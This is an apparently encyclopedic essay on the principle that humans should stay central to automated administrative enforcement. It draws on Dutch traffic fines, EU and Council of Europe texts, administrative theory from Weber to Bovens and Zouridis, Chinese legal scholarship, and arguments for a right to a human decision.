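# Keeping humans at the centre of administrative enforcement: the principle and its use in automated government decisions

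## What the principle says and how enforcement works

Administrative enforcement is action by a public authority, usually without going to court first, to detect breaches of rules, sanction them or recover money. Examples include a tax office charging a penalty for a late return, a welfare agency demanding repayment of a benefit, and a city sending out parking fines. Much of this work is comparing records, applying fixed rules and posting letters, and authorities have automated a good deal of it. Algorithmic administration means public administration in which software prepares or makes decisions about people and firms.

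Alongside this change, a principle has taken hold that people should remain central to enforcement, however much of the routine work machines do. European institutions have written it into several official texts, but their wording is loose. "Central" covers several demands, and even a single speeding fine can meet some of them but not others.

### Where enforcement starts and stops

*The Administration and You* (2024) is a handbook of administrative law from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. It defines an administrative sanction as a response to a breach of an administrative rule or a failure to comply with an administrative decision. Its examples include fines, increased charges, confiscation of goods, closure of a business, a ban on practising a profession and the loss of a licence.

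An authority that refuses a licence because the applicant no longer meets the requirements is not punishing anyone. Even withdrawing a licence may not be a punishment if, for example, the reason is a new environmental law. The same act can therefore be punitive or not, depending on why the authority took it. Similarly, deciding that someone does not qualify for a payment is part of granting benefits, while stopping or reclaiming the payment because they allegedly broke the reporting rules is enforcement. Both can harm the person, but a fine, a debt notice or a stopped payment is an adverse decision, meaning that it takes something from them. Before imposing a sanction, an authority must establish both the breach and the person's responsibility for it.

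The other boundary of administrative enforcement is with criminal prosecution, and in Dutch traffic law it depends on speed. The Netherlands moved minor traffic offences out of criminal law, and a driver slightly over the limit is now a "person concerned" instead of a suspect, according to *Speeding offence Netherlands* by the law firm Law & More. At more than 30 km/h over the limit, or 40 on a motorway, the case falls under criminal law and goes on the driver's criminal record, according to the same source. A recital of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, similarly excludes systems built for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the high-risk class for law enforcement. The recital is reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

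A state cannot escape the guarantees of a criminal trial just by relabelling a penalty. The European Court of Human Rights applies the Engel criteria: how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe a penalty the person risks. Either of the last two can be enough to make the penalty criminal. The Council of Europe gives the example of an Italian competition authority that fined a company six million euros. The Court treated the fine as a criminal penalty but found no violation, because courts with full jurisdiction had reviewed it. An authority may therefore impose a penalty first and leave court review until later, which makes it much easier to issue millions of fines.

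### One speeding fine from camera to payment

Section controls, which measure average speed over a stretch of road, recorded 2,026,939 speeding offences in the Netherlands in 2022, and the average speeding fine that year was €62.88, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *More than eight million traffic violations in 2022* (2023). Suppose one of those offences involved a car that averaged a few kilometres per hour over the limit.

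Enforcement begins with collecting data. Cameras record the number plate and the time at both ends of a stretch of road, and software calculates the speed. An officer with a speed gun could do the same for a handful of cars. People still decide where the equipment goes, including the locations of the first ten "flexible" cameras, which the authorities installed in 2022 and which stay in one place for about two months.

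The next step is to select cases. Software compares each speed with the limit and produces a flag, which marks the case as a suspected breach. A police officer at the roadside would make this choice by eye, deciding which cars to stop. Selection is simple for speeding because the cameras measure every vehicle. It is much harder for a tax or benefits authority that can investigate only a fraction of its files.

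The authority then has to establish the speed, the limit in force and the identity of the vehicle. Software can supply all three by reading the plate and consulting two databases. A person looking at the photograph might spot a misread plate, but neither a person nor software can detect from it that a branch had grown over the speed sign. According to Law & More's *Speeding in the Netherlands*, appeals based on missing, obscured or contradictory signs regularly succeed, provided the driver has dated photographs as proof. In practice, the person who receives the fine has to notice this kind of error.

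Applying the rule takes one subtraction and a legal decision about who is liable. Under Dutch law, the number plate determines liability. The owner must pay even if someone else was driving, and the CJIB, the central agency that collects the fines, tells owners that appealing on that ground is pointless. The driver's identity is probably the hardest fact for a camera to establish, and the legislature has made it irrelevant. The process can run without an official partly because of the camera and partly because of this liability rule.

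Choosing the sanction takes little judgement. Minor violations carry standard fines under the administrative traffic act, according to *Which are the sanction types for traffic violations?* by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. Software looks up the amount. A person could consider that a driver was on the way to a hospital, but only where the law allowed it.

The authority then notifies the person of the decision, and software can also print and address the letter. According to the Council of Europe, in most legal systems a decision has no legal effect on the person concerned unless the authority has properly notified them. An official would contribute at this step by explaining the letter to someone who does not understand it.

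The owner now has six weeks to appeal to the public prosecutor, and after that she can go to the subdistrict court. Software can register the appeal, check the date and sort it by subject, but a person needs to weigh any argument that nobody foresaw. In a highly automated process, this may be the first time that anyone looks at the case. Before the case can go to a judge, the owner must pay administrative costs and the fine as security, or at least €225 of the fine if it is larger, according to CJIB's *Do you disagree with the Public Prosecutor's decision?*.

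Collection is the last stage. Software can match incoming payments to fines and send reminders, and a person can agree to instalments or notice that a debtor is in serious trouble. The Council of Europe accepts that algorithmic systems may carry out decisions, provided the authority informs the people affected. It also treats suspending enforcement during an appeal as the default unless the law provides otherwise. The Dutch demand for security nearly reverses that default for anyone who wants a court hearing.

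### Discretion, written rules and learned models

The fine in this example is a bound decision, meaning that the law fixes the outcome once the authority has established the facts. Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes or, in the Council of Europe's words, between "several legally admissible solutions". An inspector who finds a dirty kitchen has discretion if he may warn the owner, fine him or close the restaurant. Bound decisions often need judgement too, because somebody has to find the facts first, and sensible people may disagree about whether a driver could see a sign.

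Software comes in two broad kinds, and a single speeding case can involve both. In the first, a programmer writes the rules by hand, such as the fine for each range of excess speed, and an official can check those rules against the statute. The second is a learned model, which developers train on a large number of examples, such as past cases or pictures of number plates. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The model typically returns a score or a best guess, and no part of it corresponds to a section of the law.

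A mistaken rule gives the same wrong answer in every case it covers, so one successful complaint can reveal all the other errors. A model, by contrast, may perform well on average and still misread a number plate with one muddy character. The Council of Europe also warns that if inspectors used to watch one group more closely than others, a model's training data will be lopsided, and the results may be unfair even though the data and the algorithm are both technically correct.

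A separate scale describes how much of a decision is left to a person. An official can decide alone. In a hybrid decision, an official formally decides on the basis of a software output. A fully automated decision takes effect without any person having judged the case. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparative study of how different legal systems handle such decisions, Ferrari Zumbini argues that lawyers now need this scale as well as the old division between bound and discretionary acts. Her example of a decision that is both bound and fully automated is the speed camera fine. Her example of a hybrid decision with discretion is a social benefit that an official awards after seeing a score. Some bound decisions are still made entirely by officials, because money or training is lacking or because politicians prefer it.

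Increasing human involvement takes a lot of staff time. If officials spent one minute on each of eight million violations a year, the total would be about 133,000 hours, and a minute is not long to examine a photograph, a speed and a stretch of road.

Ferrari Zumbini also argues that automating a discretionary decision moves the discretion to an earlier stage rather than removing it, which complicates any count of the humans in a process. In her example of a hospital waiting list, a doctor or administrator used to compare patients one at a time. Automation replaces those comparisons with weights for age, severity and other factors, fixed in advance for everyone. Similarly, if a government wanted its automated speeding fines to spare people in hardship, someone would have to define hardship before the first case arrived, without having met any of the drivers.

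### What the official texts promise

The European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2022) contains the broadest formulation: "People are at the centre of the digital transformation in the European Union." The presidents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed it on 15 December 2022, as Pingen reports in *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles Signed* (2023). In it, the three institutions also commit to ensuring that algorithmic systems enable "human supervision of all outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights". A speeding fine would arguably fall outside this commitment unless one takes a broad view of which outcomes affect fundamental rights.

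The signatories were more specific about employment, promising to guarantee human oversight in important decisions affecting workers. The passage on digital public services covers electronic identity, access and the re-use of public information, but does not mention penalties. By its own terms, the declaration also does not change the content of legal rules. The European Commission monitors how the Union and its member states apply it and publishes a report each year, so the pressure it exerts is political.

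The AI Act is binding law, and Article 1 lists among its purposes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" (European Commission, *Article 1*). The text as amended in July 2026 keeps the phrase (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 1*). "Human-centric" here describes a technology, in a sentence that also covers the internal market and innovation. The Act backs the aim with duties of human oversight for high-risk systems, but an official cannot tell from the term alone who should decide a case.

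The Council of Europe's handbook is the most specific of the three on enforcement, although it rests largely on recommendations that do not bind states. It is also broader than the AI Act in one respect, since it covers any automated support for a decision, whether or not the technique counts as AI. Under the handbook, officials should generally exercise any discretion themselves. For sanctions, it calls for "meaningful human involvement by competent public officials", before or after the decision depending on its nature. Because that involvement can come afterwards, a fine can be issued without any official having seen it, so long as a competent one can examine it later. The handbook is even less strict about parking fines, for which it accepts simplified procedures without the consent of the person fined.

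### Three meanings of "central"

Three separate demands underlie these formulations. First, an official with the power to decide otherwise must judge the case. Second, the authority must treat the affected person as an individual, so that facts about her can change the result and she has a chance to supply them. Third, a public body must answer for the outcome by giving reasons, correcting errors and paying for the damage it causes.

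An ordinary camera fine that software handles from start to finish fully meets only the last of these demands. No official has judged the case. The authority hardly treats the owner as an individual either, since it finds her through a register and fines her regardless of who was driving. When a rental company appeals, the CJIB does send a new fine to the customer who hired the car, but an owner who lent her car to a relative gets no such relief. A public body does answer for the fine, which falls under the authority of the public prosecutor. The prosecutor must deal with an appeal, and a court can review the result.

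If a clerk checks every photograph before the letter goes out, an official is judging the case, at least on the plate and the speed. But this doesn't help the owner who lent out her car. Even if the clerk believes her completely, the fine has to go ahead because the law makes her story irrelevant.

Penalties can also be individualised without adding an official. European data protection authorities considered such a scheme for speeding fines in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). A fine based purely on camera evidence is an automated decision, but it need not involve profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. It becomes a decision based on profiling if the system monitors a driver's habits over time and sets the amount according to, for instance, earlier violations.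 Such a fine fits the driver more closely than a flat rate does, although no official has reviewed it. It is open to dispute whether this treats the driver as an individual, since the software takes account of her record but not her reasons for speeding.

A police stop comes closest to the traditional picture. An officer sees the car and speaks to the driver, and SWOV notes that the fine goes to the offender instead of the owner. But if the driver could not appeal, a person would have judged the case individually on behalf of an authority that answered to nobody. The opposite failure is easier to imagine with software, where an authority might tell the owner that a private supplier built the camera system and nobody in the office can explain the reading. The Council of Europe rules out that excuse, holding that an authority that buys a system remains liable for what the system does and must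 still give the person reasons for the decision.

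## Where the principle comes from in theories of administration

For much of the twentieth century, writers on administration worried more about officials than about machines. They feared that an official with wide discretion could refuse a request because he disliked the person making it. The demand for human judgement in enforcement came later, partly in reaction to the rules governments had written to limit that discretion. Some of the best arguments for automation still rest on the older fear.

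### Weber's impartial official

The German sociologist Max Weber described an ideal official in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death. This official holds a salaried post with defined powers, works from written files under a superior, and applies general rules "without regard for persons", so friendship, dislike and pity do not affect the decision. Weber contrasted him with older kinds of official, who had bought their posts or owed them to a ruler's favour, and who could treat people differently according to who they were.

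This impersonality protects people. If two shopkeepers file a tax return late and one of them is the inspector's cousin, both pay the same penalty. Both can also work out beforehand what lateness will cost them.

Dutch student grants show what can happen without such rules. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe a department whose officials knew many students personally and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They might also give a woman a smaller grant than a man because they reasoned that she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The officials treated applicants as individuals, but students could not learn from any law which facts about them would count.

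Weber saw that his model led towards something mechanical. He discussed the image of the judge as an automaton that takes in papers and a fee at the top and puts out a judgment at the bottom. He remarked that lawyers rejected this image angrily, perhaps because a fully bureaucratic justice would come close to it. An automated speeding fine is even closer to the image. Bovens and Zouridis accept that an agency run by software is the high point of rational authority by Weber's standards, since the system "will not look out the window to check whether you have come by car".

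### Lipsky's front line

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion. He found that they were far from Weber's ideal and could hardly be otherwise. He argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, even when a legislature writes the rule on unemployment benefit, a welfare worker decides whether a claimant has looked hard enough for work.

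Lipsky's officials face conflicting demands to treat like cases alike and to respond to the person in front of them. For example, a claimant who missed a deadline because he could not read the letter has broken the same rule as one who ignored it. Treating them identically is fair in Weber's sense, but it overlooks an important difference between them. If an official excuses the first claimant, she needs a reason that she would also accept from the next person.

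Limited resources make this worse. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) point out in *Automated Discretion* that a tax authority would need far more staff than it has to check every return fully, and that a welfare office cannot investigate every applicant's whole situation. Officials cope by sorting people into familiar types, taking the easy cases first and making others wait. Lipsky's work therefore only partly supports the case for more people in enforcement. He showed that officials make policy and that cases need judgement, but also that overworked officials often process people in bulk, so having a human decide does not guarantee individual attention.

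In continental Europe, according to Bovens and Zouridis, legislatures and courts spent decades limiting these officials' discretion. The courts developed principles such as equality and proportionality, which requires that a measure be no harsher than its aim and the circumstances justify. Superiors had to countersign unusual decisions, legal staff checked some decisions in advance, and citizens gained cheap access to administrative courts. All of these controls depend on an identifiable official having made a decision in a particular case.

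### Inspectors, reasonableness and escalation

Most of Lipsky's officials hand out services as well as penalties. Robert Kagan and Eugene Bardach's *Going by the Book* (1982) focuses on enforcement by American inspectors of factories, food, pollution and the like. It examines inspectors who apply a rule where it makes no sense. For example, a regulation might require a guard rail around every raised platform in a factory, including one that nobody ever climbs. An inspector who cites the factory for not having a rail there is enforcing the law correctly, but the rail would protect no one.

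Kagan and Bardach called this regulatory unreasonableness and distinguished it from unresponsiveness, the refusal even to consider the factory's argument for an exception. They traced both to a distrust of officials. Legislators believed agencies had grown too friendly with industry, so they wrote stricter rules and left inspectors less room to overlook a breach. One result was resentment, since a manager who has paid for a useless rail is less inclined to tell the inspector about a faulty boiler and more inclined to contest the next citation. In their account, a good inspector knows which breaches matter and will let a trivial one pass in return for quick work on a dangerous one.

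Weber's worry applies here, because an inspector who ignores the missing rail for a sensible reason leaves the same empty file as one who ignores it as a favour to a friend. Kagan and Bardach's remedy needs competent, honest inspectors and some way of checking that they are. Still, their criticism applies directly to automation, because a program that issues a citation whenever a sensor reports a breach will always reproduce the legalistic inspection they described.

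The American lawyer Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite tried to work out when an enforcer should be lenient and when harsh. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they arranged enforcement measures in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence withdrawal. The regulator normally begins at the bottom, moves up only when the firm fails to cooperate, and comes down again when the firm puts things right.

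The reasoning draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do. If the regulator only ever persuades, a firm that cares only about profit will evade the rules. But if the regulator always punishes, a firm that would have complied willingly learns that goodwill brings it no benefit. Escalation is meant to deal with both firms using one strategy. Suppose that compliance costs a firm €10,000 a year while the inspector trusts it, that evasion would cut the cost to €4,000 for one year, and that strict enforcement afterwards would raise it to €15,000. Evasion then gains the firm €6,000 once and loses it €5,000 in every later year of strict enforcement, so after two such years the firm is €4,000 worse off than if it had complied.

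The calculation works only if the regulator and the firm deal with each other again and the regulator remembers the firm's earlier conduct. It also requires somebody to distinguish a firm that cannot comply from one that refuses to, because a count of previous breaches does not show the difference.

Before 1990, Dutch traffic police practised a rough form of responsive enforcement at the roadside. Bovens and Zouridis recount that an officer who stopped a speeding driver would judge from the driver's manner whether a warning would be enough, and would ticket those who seemed likely to ignore one. This practice also rewarded drivers who knew how to talk to police officers.

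### What would make a decision acceptable

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, asked why anyone should accept an administrative decision as just. He studied the American disability benefits programme, which decided an enormous number of claims, and found three answers in people's criticisms of it. Each answer implies different roles for the official and the citizen.

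| Mashaw's model | What makes the decision acceptable | The official | The citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality | It carries out the programme accurately and at reasonable cost | Processes information under supervision | Supplies facts |
| Professional treatment | It serves the needs of the person | Uses trained judgement, as a doctor does | Is a client who needs help |
| Moral judgement | It settles fairly what the person deserves | Hears the parties as a neutral judge | Argues her own case |

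If a woman keeps drawing a benefit after starting work, an agency following bureaucratic rationality compares her wages with her declarations and calculates the overpayment. An official following the professional model asks why she did not report the job and, if illness was the reason, tries to arrange help as well as repayment. Under the model of moral judgement, she gets a hearing, because stopping her money and calling her dishonest are accusations she is entitled to answer.

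Software suits the first of these models best. Mashaw considered that model a form of justice in its own right, and the most promising one for a programme of such size, provided the agency managed its own quality well. He doubted that more court hearings would do much for the mass of claimants. He also thought the models conflict. An agency that spends time on hearings has less time to process claims, and an official who bends the rules for one claimant, as a doctor might for a patient, makes the programme less predictable for everyone else. A demand for "human" enforcement can therefore mean a demand for care or for a fair trial, which require different people with different training.

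Janet and Robert Denhardt's article *The New Public Service* (2000) replied to the New Public Management, a reform movement that brought business methods into government. *算法行政* (Liu, Zheng and Cao, 2024), a Chinese review of 58 English-language papers on algorithms in public administration, dates that movement to the 1980s and describes it as a response to complaints that traditional bureaucracy was slow and inflexible. Reformers spoke of customers and said government should "steer". The Denhardts answered that officials should serve citizens, who share in deciding what the public interest is. They also argued that officials must answer to the law, professional standards and the community as well as to their managers.

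The Dutch fines agency, the CJIB, shows the difference. According to Bovens and Zouridis, its penalty notices at first carried no telephone number because the agency did not think "customers" should be able to approach it. Later it wanted to be more accessible. A telephone number is good customer service, but a person who has to pay a fine, unlike most customers, cannot go elsewhere. On the Denhardts' view, she should also have some say, along with everyone else, in how the system treats people like her. The Denhardts say less about the act of coercion itself. An official who fines a restaurant may be serving its customers and neighbours, but the owner will not feel served, and the Denhardts offer little guidance on how much weight to give his side of the story.

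### From the street to the system

All these writers assumed that somebody decides each case. Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, argued in 2002 that this was ceasing to be true in large agencies. They described three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and decide their cases, and computers at most store data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case, but software assesses it and the official mostly types in data and confirms the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from beginning to end. The remaining staff design systems, manage production, or answer questions and objections from the public.

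The student grants department went through all three. In the mid-1960s its computers stored information and printed letters. To print standard letters, the department needed standard categories of decision. These required a standard way of assessing applications, which in turn determined what information the department should collect. By the early 1980s, officers were formally responsible for decisions, but in practice they approved them by pressing a button. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and from then on applicants reached a person only by lodging a formal objection. During the 1990s the jobs of the staff who typed in the forms also began to disappear, because applicants entered their own data.

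In traffic enforcement, the change happened almost overnight. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why the driver had been speeding, whether he had done it before and whether he had endangered anyone. After the move to administrative law, the fine was fixed. Bovens and Zouridis wrote that a prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine when a road sign was missing. That claim now looks too strong, given the successful appeals that Law & More reports.

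Bovens and Zouridis, like Ferrari Zumbini, hold that automation moves discretion rather than removing it. In their account, it passes to the people who turn the law into software, who have to decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. In the student finance system, an administrative court later rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses.

The old controls do not fit designers well. A court can examine how an official applied a rule to Ms Jansen, but a designer has never heard of her and has in effect drafted a rule. Bovens and Zouridis therefore treated this as a matter of political control. They wanted parliament to review how an agency translates a law into software, and agencies to publish their decision trees and checklists. For people whom the program does not fit, they proposed hardship clauses, panels of affected citizens, and a guarantee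 that a member of staff will assess their individual situation on request. They did not ask for an official in every case, and accepted that authorities in a large welfare state can no longer justify each decision separately.

The argument rests mainly on two large, centralised Dutch agencies that apply laws of the form "if this, then that". Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge that a law requiring an official to weigh several interests is much harder to program. They also cite research that counts against simply putting an official at the end of the process. Groothuis and Svensson found that the legal quality of decisions improved strongly when an expert system supported them fully, and that most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the screen-level agency, in which a person confirms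 the computer's proposal, might be the worst of the three arrangements.

### The later revision

Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2020 and added two groups to the list of people who hold discretion. The first is a small group of software developers at the CJIB, who now work in a separate building and propose improvements to the system. They cannot adopt anything themselves, but they steer much of the development. The second is data analysts, who look for patterns that suggest which tax returns to check or which unpaid fines are worth a debt collector's time. Neither group handles individual cases, and a minister or senior manager must still formally approve what they propose, so the claim that they hold discretion is about their influence in practice.

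Agencies have also joined their systems into chains. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications using municipal birth records, and another agency's computers then used the result to prepare a supplementary payment. About 90% of the 11 million annual tax returns were decided without an official, and each decision fixed an official income figure that other public bodies could use. A mistake at the start of such a chain can lead to a wrong decision by an authority that did not make the mistake. Even a willing official may find it difficult to correct, since some systems could not delete a withdrawn decision and could only attach a note marking it as wrong. In both agencies, even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

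This weakens one of the hopes of 2002, because publishing the decision rules is a sensible remedy only if somebody can find them. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018) had already concluded that the hierarchical, judicial and political controls of the street-level era were no longer enough.

Other research suggests that front-line officials have kept more freedom than the original account implied. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study of Dutch inspectorates in which technology reduced inspectors' freedom to act, but the inspectors behaved strategically to protect it. They also discuss Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials still interpreted rules and made choices, but less visibly. On that view, computerisation had hidden discretion rather than moved it. Both accounts can be right, because an official who no longer decides the outcome may still choose what to enter on the form. Hupe (2013),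 in *Dimensions of Discretion*, warns that "discretion" has several meanings. Here it includes at least the formal power to decide and the practical ability to influence a result.

In a study reviewed by Liu and colleagues, Meijer and others distinguished an "algorithmic cage", in which software tightens control over staff, from an "algorithmic colleague", which supports professional judgement. Which of them an organisation ended up with depended on its norms and on how its people understood the system, not on the technical features. Zouridis and colleagues limit their claims to large agencies that produce decisions in bulk, and do not extend them to traditional street-level work such as policing or teaching.

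### Chinese scholarship on officers and machines

Chinese legal scholars have written about policing, and their most troubling examples involve officers who are present but can do very little. In *自动化行政中的人工干预机制*, an article on human intervention in automated administration, Shi Lidong (2022) disputes the common assumption that partial automation is safe because a person remains involved. He argues that police systems already govern both the officers who use them and the citizens whose cases they process, which he calls technological despotism.

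One of his cases concerns drivers in the city of Zhuhai who obstruct traffic by not moving their vehicles after an accident. The local regulation allows a fine of 200 to 500 yuan, but the provincial traffic police platform fixed the amount at 500. Officers in Zhuhai could issue a penalty notice only through the platform, so every driver received the maximum and officers could not use the discretion the legislature had given them.

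In another dispute, the national traffic system blocked officers from printing a vehicle inspection certificate until the owner had dealt with outstanding traffic violations. The road safety law contains no such condition, as the Supreme People's Court had confirmed in 2007. Local police forces repeatedly lost in court and reported the problem to their superiors, but still could not issue the certificates, sometimes even after a court had ordered them to. Shi attributes this partly to who builds the systems. In one Shenzhen district, frontline officers used 70 systems, but their own sub-bureau had built only ten. The rest came from the city, the province or the ministry, and the officers had no authority to change the settings.

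Citizens face the same obstacle. In Zhaotong, police entered Wang Li in a database of drug users after somebody used her identity. When she complained, the local police removed the entry and gave her a document confirming the mistake, but other police systems had already copied the entry. She could not get a residence permit and lost her driving licence. The local police asked a higher authority three times to delete the error, without success.

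Because these cases reached the courts, they cannot show how often such things happen. They do show that an officer can know the right answer and want to give it, but have no means of doing so. Shi therefore wants a manual route for cases that the system cannot handle and more control for local officers over the systems they use. Where a human decision and a machine decision differ, he wants the human decision to prevail. Wang (2025), in *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑*, an article on how digital systems redistribute administrative powers, describes a similar movement of authority between levels of government, and adds that public–private digital infrastructure can shift public decisions to companies that nobody holds to account.

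Qi Yanping is far more comfortable with impersonal enforcement. In *The Digitization of Jurisprudence of Administrative Rule of Law*, Qi (2025) argues that the move from officials to interfaces continues a long development in which law has made enforcement less subjective, an argument Weber would recognise. Qi also agrees with Shi that technology comes to dominate both officials' powers and citizens' rights, but he does not conclude that officials must return to the process. He thinks automated enforcement can be legitimate if the systems are secure and reliable, the scales that replace discretion have a scientific basis, and society accepts that administrative rules should run as algorithms.

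Qi still requires law to remain founded on persons. Only people, Qi argues, can stand in a legal relationship with the administration, and legal responsibility must continue to rest on free will. This matters a good deal for enforcement, because a fine treats somebody as answerable for a breach. An authority could remove every official from the scene and still satisfy Qi, as long as it did not reduce the person it fines to a data point that matched a rule. Deciding how a program should establish responsibility is harder than deciding how it should measure speed. Zhang's (2025) article on the legal risks of digital regulation, *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, offers part of an answer. Zhang grants that digital systems make regulation more consistent and less prone to bias or emotion, but wants them to include a fixed point at which the authority hears the person concerned.

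### Common ground and conflict

None of these writers thinks officials should be free to do as they please. Kagan and Bardach's good inspector has to have reasons, and Shi wants officers to override the machine so that they can apply the law. There is also wide agreement that somebody has to decide what a vague term in a general rule covers, whether that person deals with the public or writes software. Some of the worst examples therefore fail under almost any of the theories. The Zhuhai platform treated drivers equally, but Weber's official would have had to object to it, because it replaced the range in the regulation with a figure that the regulation had not set.

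The theories disagree when a valid rule, applied to correct facts, still produces a senseless result, as with the guard rail that protects nobody. Kagan and Bardach would let the inspector waive the rule. Under Mashaw's bureaucratic model, the agency would tend to apply the rule and amend it if such cases are common. Bovens and Zouridis would look for a hardship clause, while Qi would presumably want a better scale. Each answer has a drawback that the others were meant to avoid. For example, an inspector may grant a waiver because a factory owner is polite, and a revised rule comes too late for an owner who has already paid.

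They also disagree about where scarce human attention should go. Mashaw's model of moral judgement puts a person in front of every accused claimant, a requirement usually defended on grounds of individual justice and dignity. Bovens and Zouridis thought this impossible at the scale of a modern state and relied instead on supervising the system, with an official available to those who ask. That leaves out people who never ask, including some who cannot understand the letter. Shi's cases show that asking can also fail, since an official listened to Wang Li and agreed with her, but the record stayed in place.

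## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision-maker

European law already treats human involvement as a protection in itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has wide exceptions, including decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tested the possible justifications for such a right and concluded that none supports it in general.

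People take part in every automated decision, since they choose the data and design the software. Huq therefore treats the dispute as being about when people should be involved. Someone who demands a human decision wants a person to judge their particular case, usually after the software has produced its result. The main arguments for requiring a human decision-maker are based on individual justice, dignity, role-reversibility and accountability.

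### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes much the same ideal as treating people as unique individuals. Applied to enforcement, the argument runs as follows:

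- A case may have relevant features that no rule or data set anticipated.
- A just decision takes those features into account.
- Only human judgement can do this.
- Therefore, a person should decide the case.

Suppose software treats €900 in a benefit claimant's bank account as undeclared income, when neighbours had collected the money for her sister's funeral. The software had no category for such money, and a programmer could add one only after somebody had noticed the problem and decided that the money should not count.

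Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the decision itself. In the funeral example, the question changes from what the money was for to how much there was. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees a similar change in courts that use predictive algorithms. Courts have traditionally tried to understand the actual person, whereas a prediction's authority comes from patterns across a population.

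Huq replies that good human judgement also depends on generalisation. An official who has seen 500 unexplained deposits will have a view about the next one before the claimant speaks. Software can also receive evidence specific to that claimant. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) suggests that AI might let the state attend more closely to each citizen's circumstances, although he warns of the surveillance this could bring.

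The premise that only people can deal with the unforeseen has also weakened since Binns wrote. Large language models, which are programs that respond to ordinary language, can process the claimant's explanation even though no form has a box for it. But somebody with authority has to decide whether the neighbours' money should count against her, and that depends on the purpose of the benefit rule.

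The argument also gives people a reason to want access to an official, but not an official in every case, because most people in a large caseload have nothing unusual to report. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it, but it was an ordinary factual error that a better automated check might also have caught.

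Individual justice also requires that the law let officials act on what they learn. Dutch traffic law does not let them do so when the owner has lent the car to someone else.

### Dignity

In *Osborne v Parole Board*, a case from 2013, Lord Reed connected fair procedure with the idea that human beings see themselves as responsible agents. As Sales reports the judgment, they should therefore have an opportunity to participate in decisions about them. The argument for a human decision-maker adds a claim about who must listen:

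- A person facing an adverse decision is a responsible agent, not an object to process.
- An authority respects her as an agent only if it hears what she has to say.
- Only another person can hear her in this sense.
- Therefore, a person should decide, or at least reconsider, her case.

Huq disputes the assumption that people get more respect from officials than from automated systems. In a mass system such as welfare, a claimant may face a stranger who judges her in a few minutes, discusses her failings and perhaps dislikes her. She might well prefer an impersonal letter. She may also find the official's reasoning no easier to understand, since legal procedure can baffle an untrained person as much as an algorithm does. Huq also suspects that the wish for human contact may be temporary.

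Some evidence supports the other side. Huq cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues linking fair treatment by officials to people's later willingness to comply with the law, but notes that other researchers have since challenged these findings.

Huq's reply works better against the claim that people feel better after seeing an official than against the claim that the state owes them a hearing, because an authority whose interviews are rushed and hostile could hold better ones. Huq also admits that he may have no complete answer to the legal scholar T. R. S. Allan, who ties the law's moral claim on citizens to their taking part as equals, but he simply does not find that view compelling.

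The premise that only a person can hear a claimant is harder to assess. A program can record her explanation and reply sensibly, but no official has then accepted or rejected what she says about herself. This matters little when the decision is about a late fee, but it matters a good deal when the decision is a finding that she was dishonest.

### Role-reversibility

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, are less concerned with how well someone judges than with whether she could ever be in the other person's position. In outline, their argument is:

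- In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgement in the same way themselves.
- Software can never stand in the place of the person whose case it decides.
- Therefore, people should keep certain judgements, even if software becomes better at them.

One argument for requiring a human decision-maker uses the criminal jury as its main example. A juror who convicts a stranger could one day be the defendant, and knowing this should make her take the decision seriously. By this reasoning, the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

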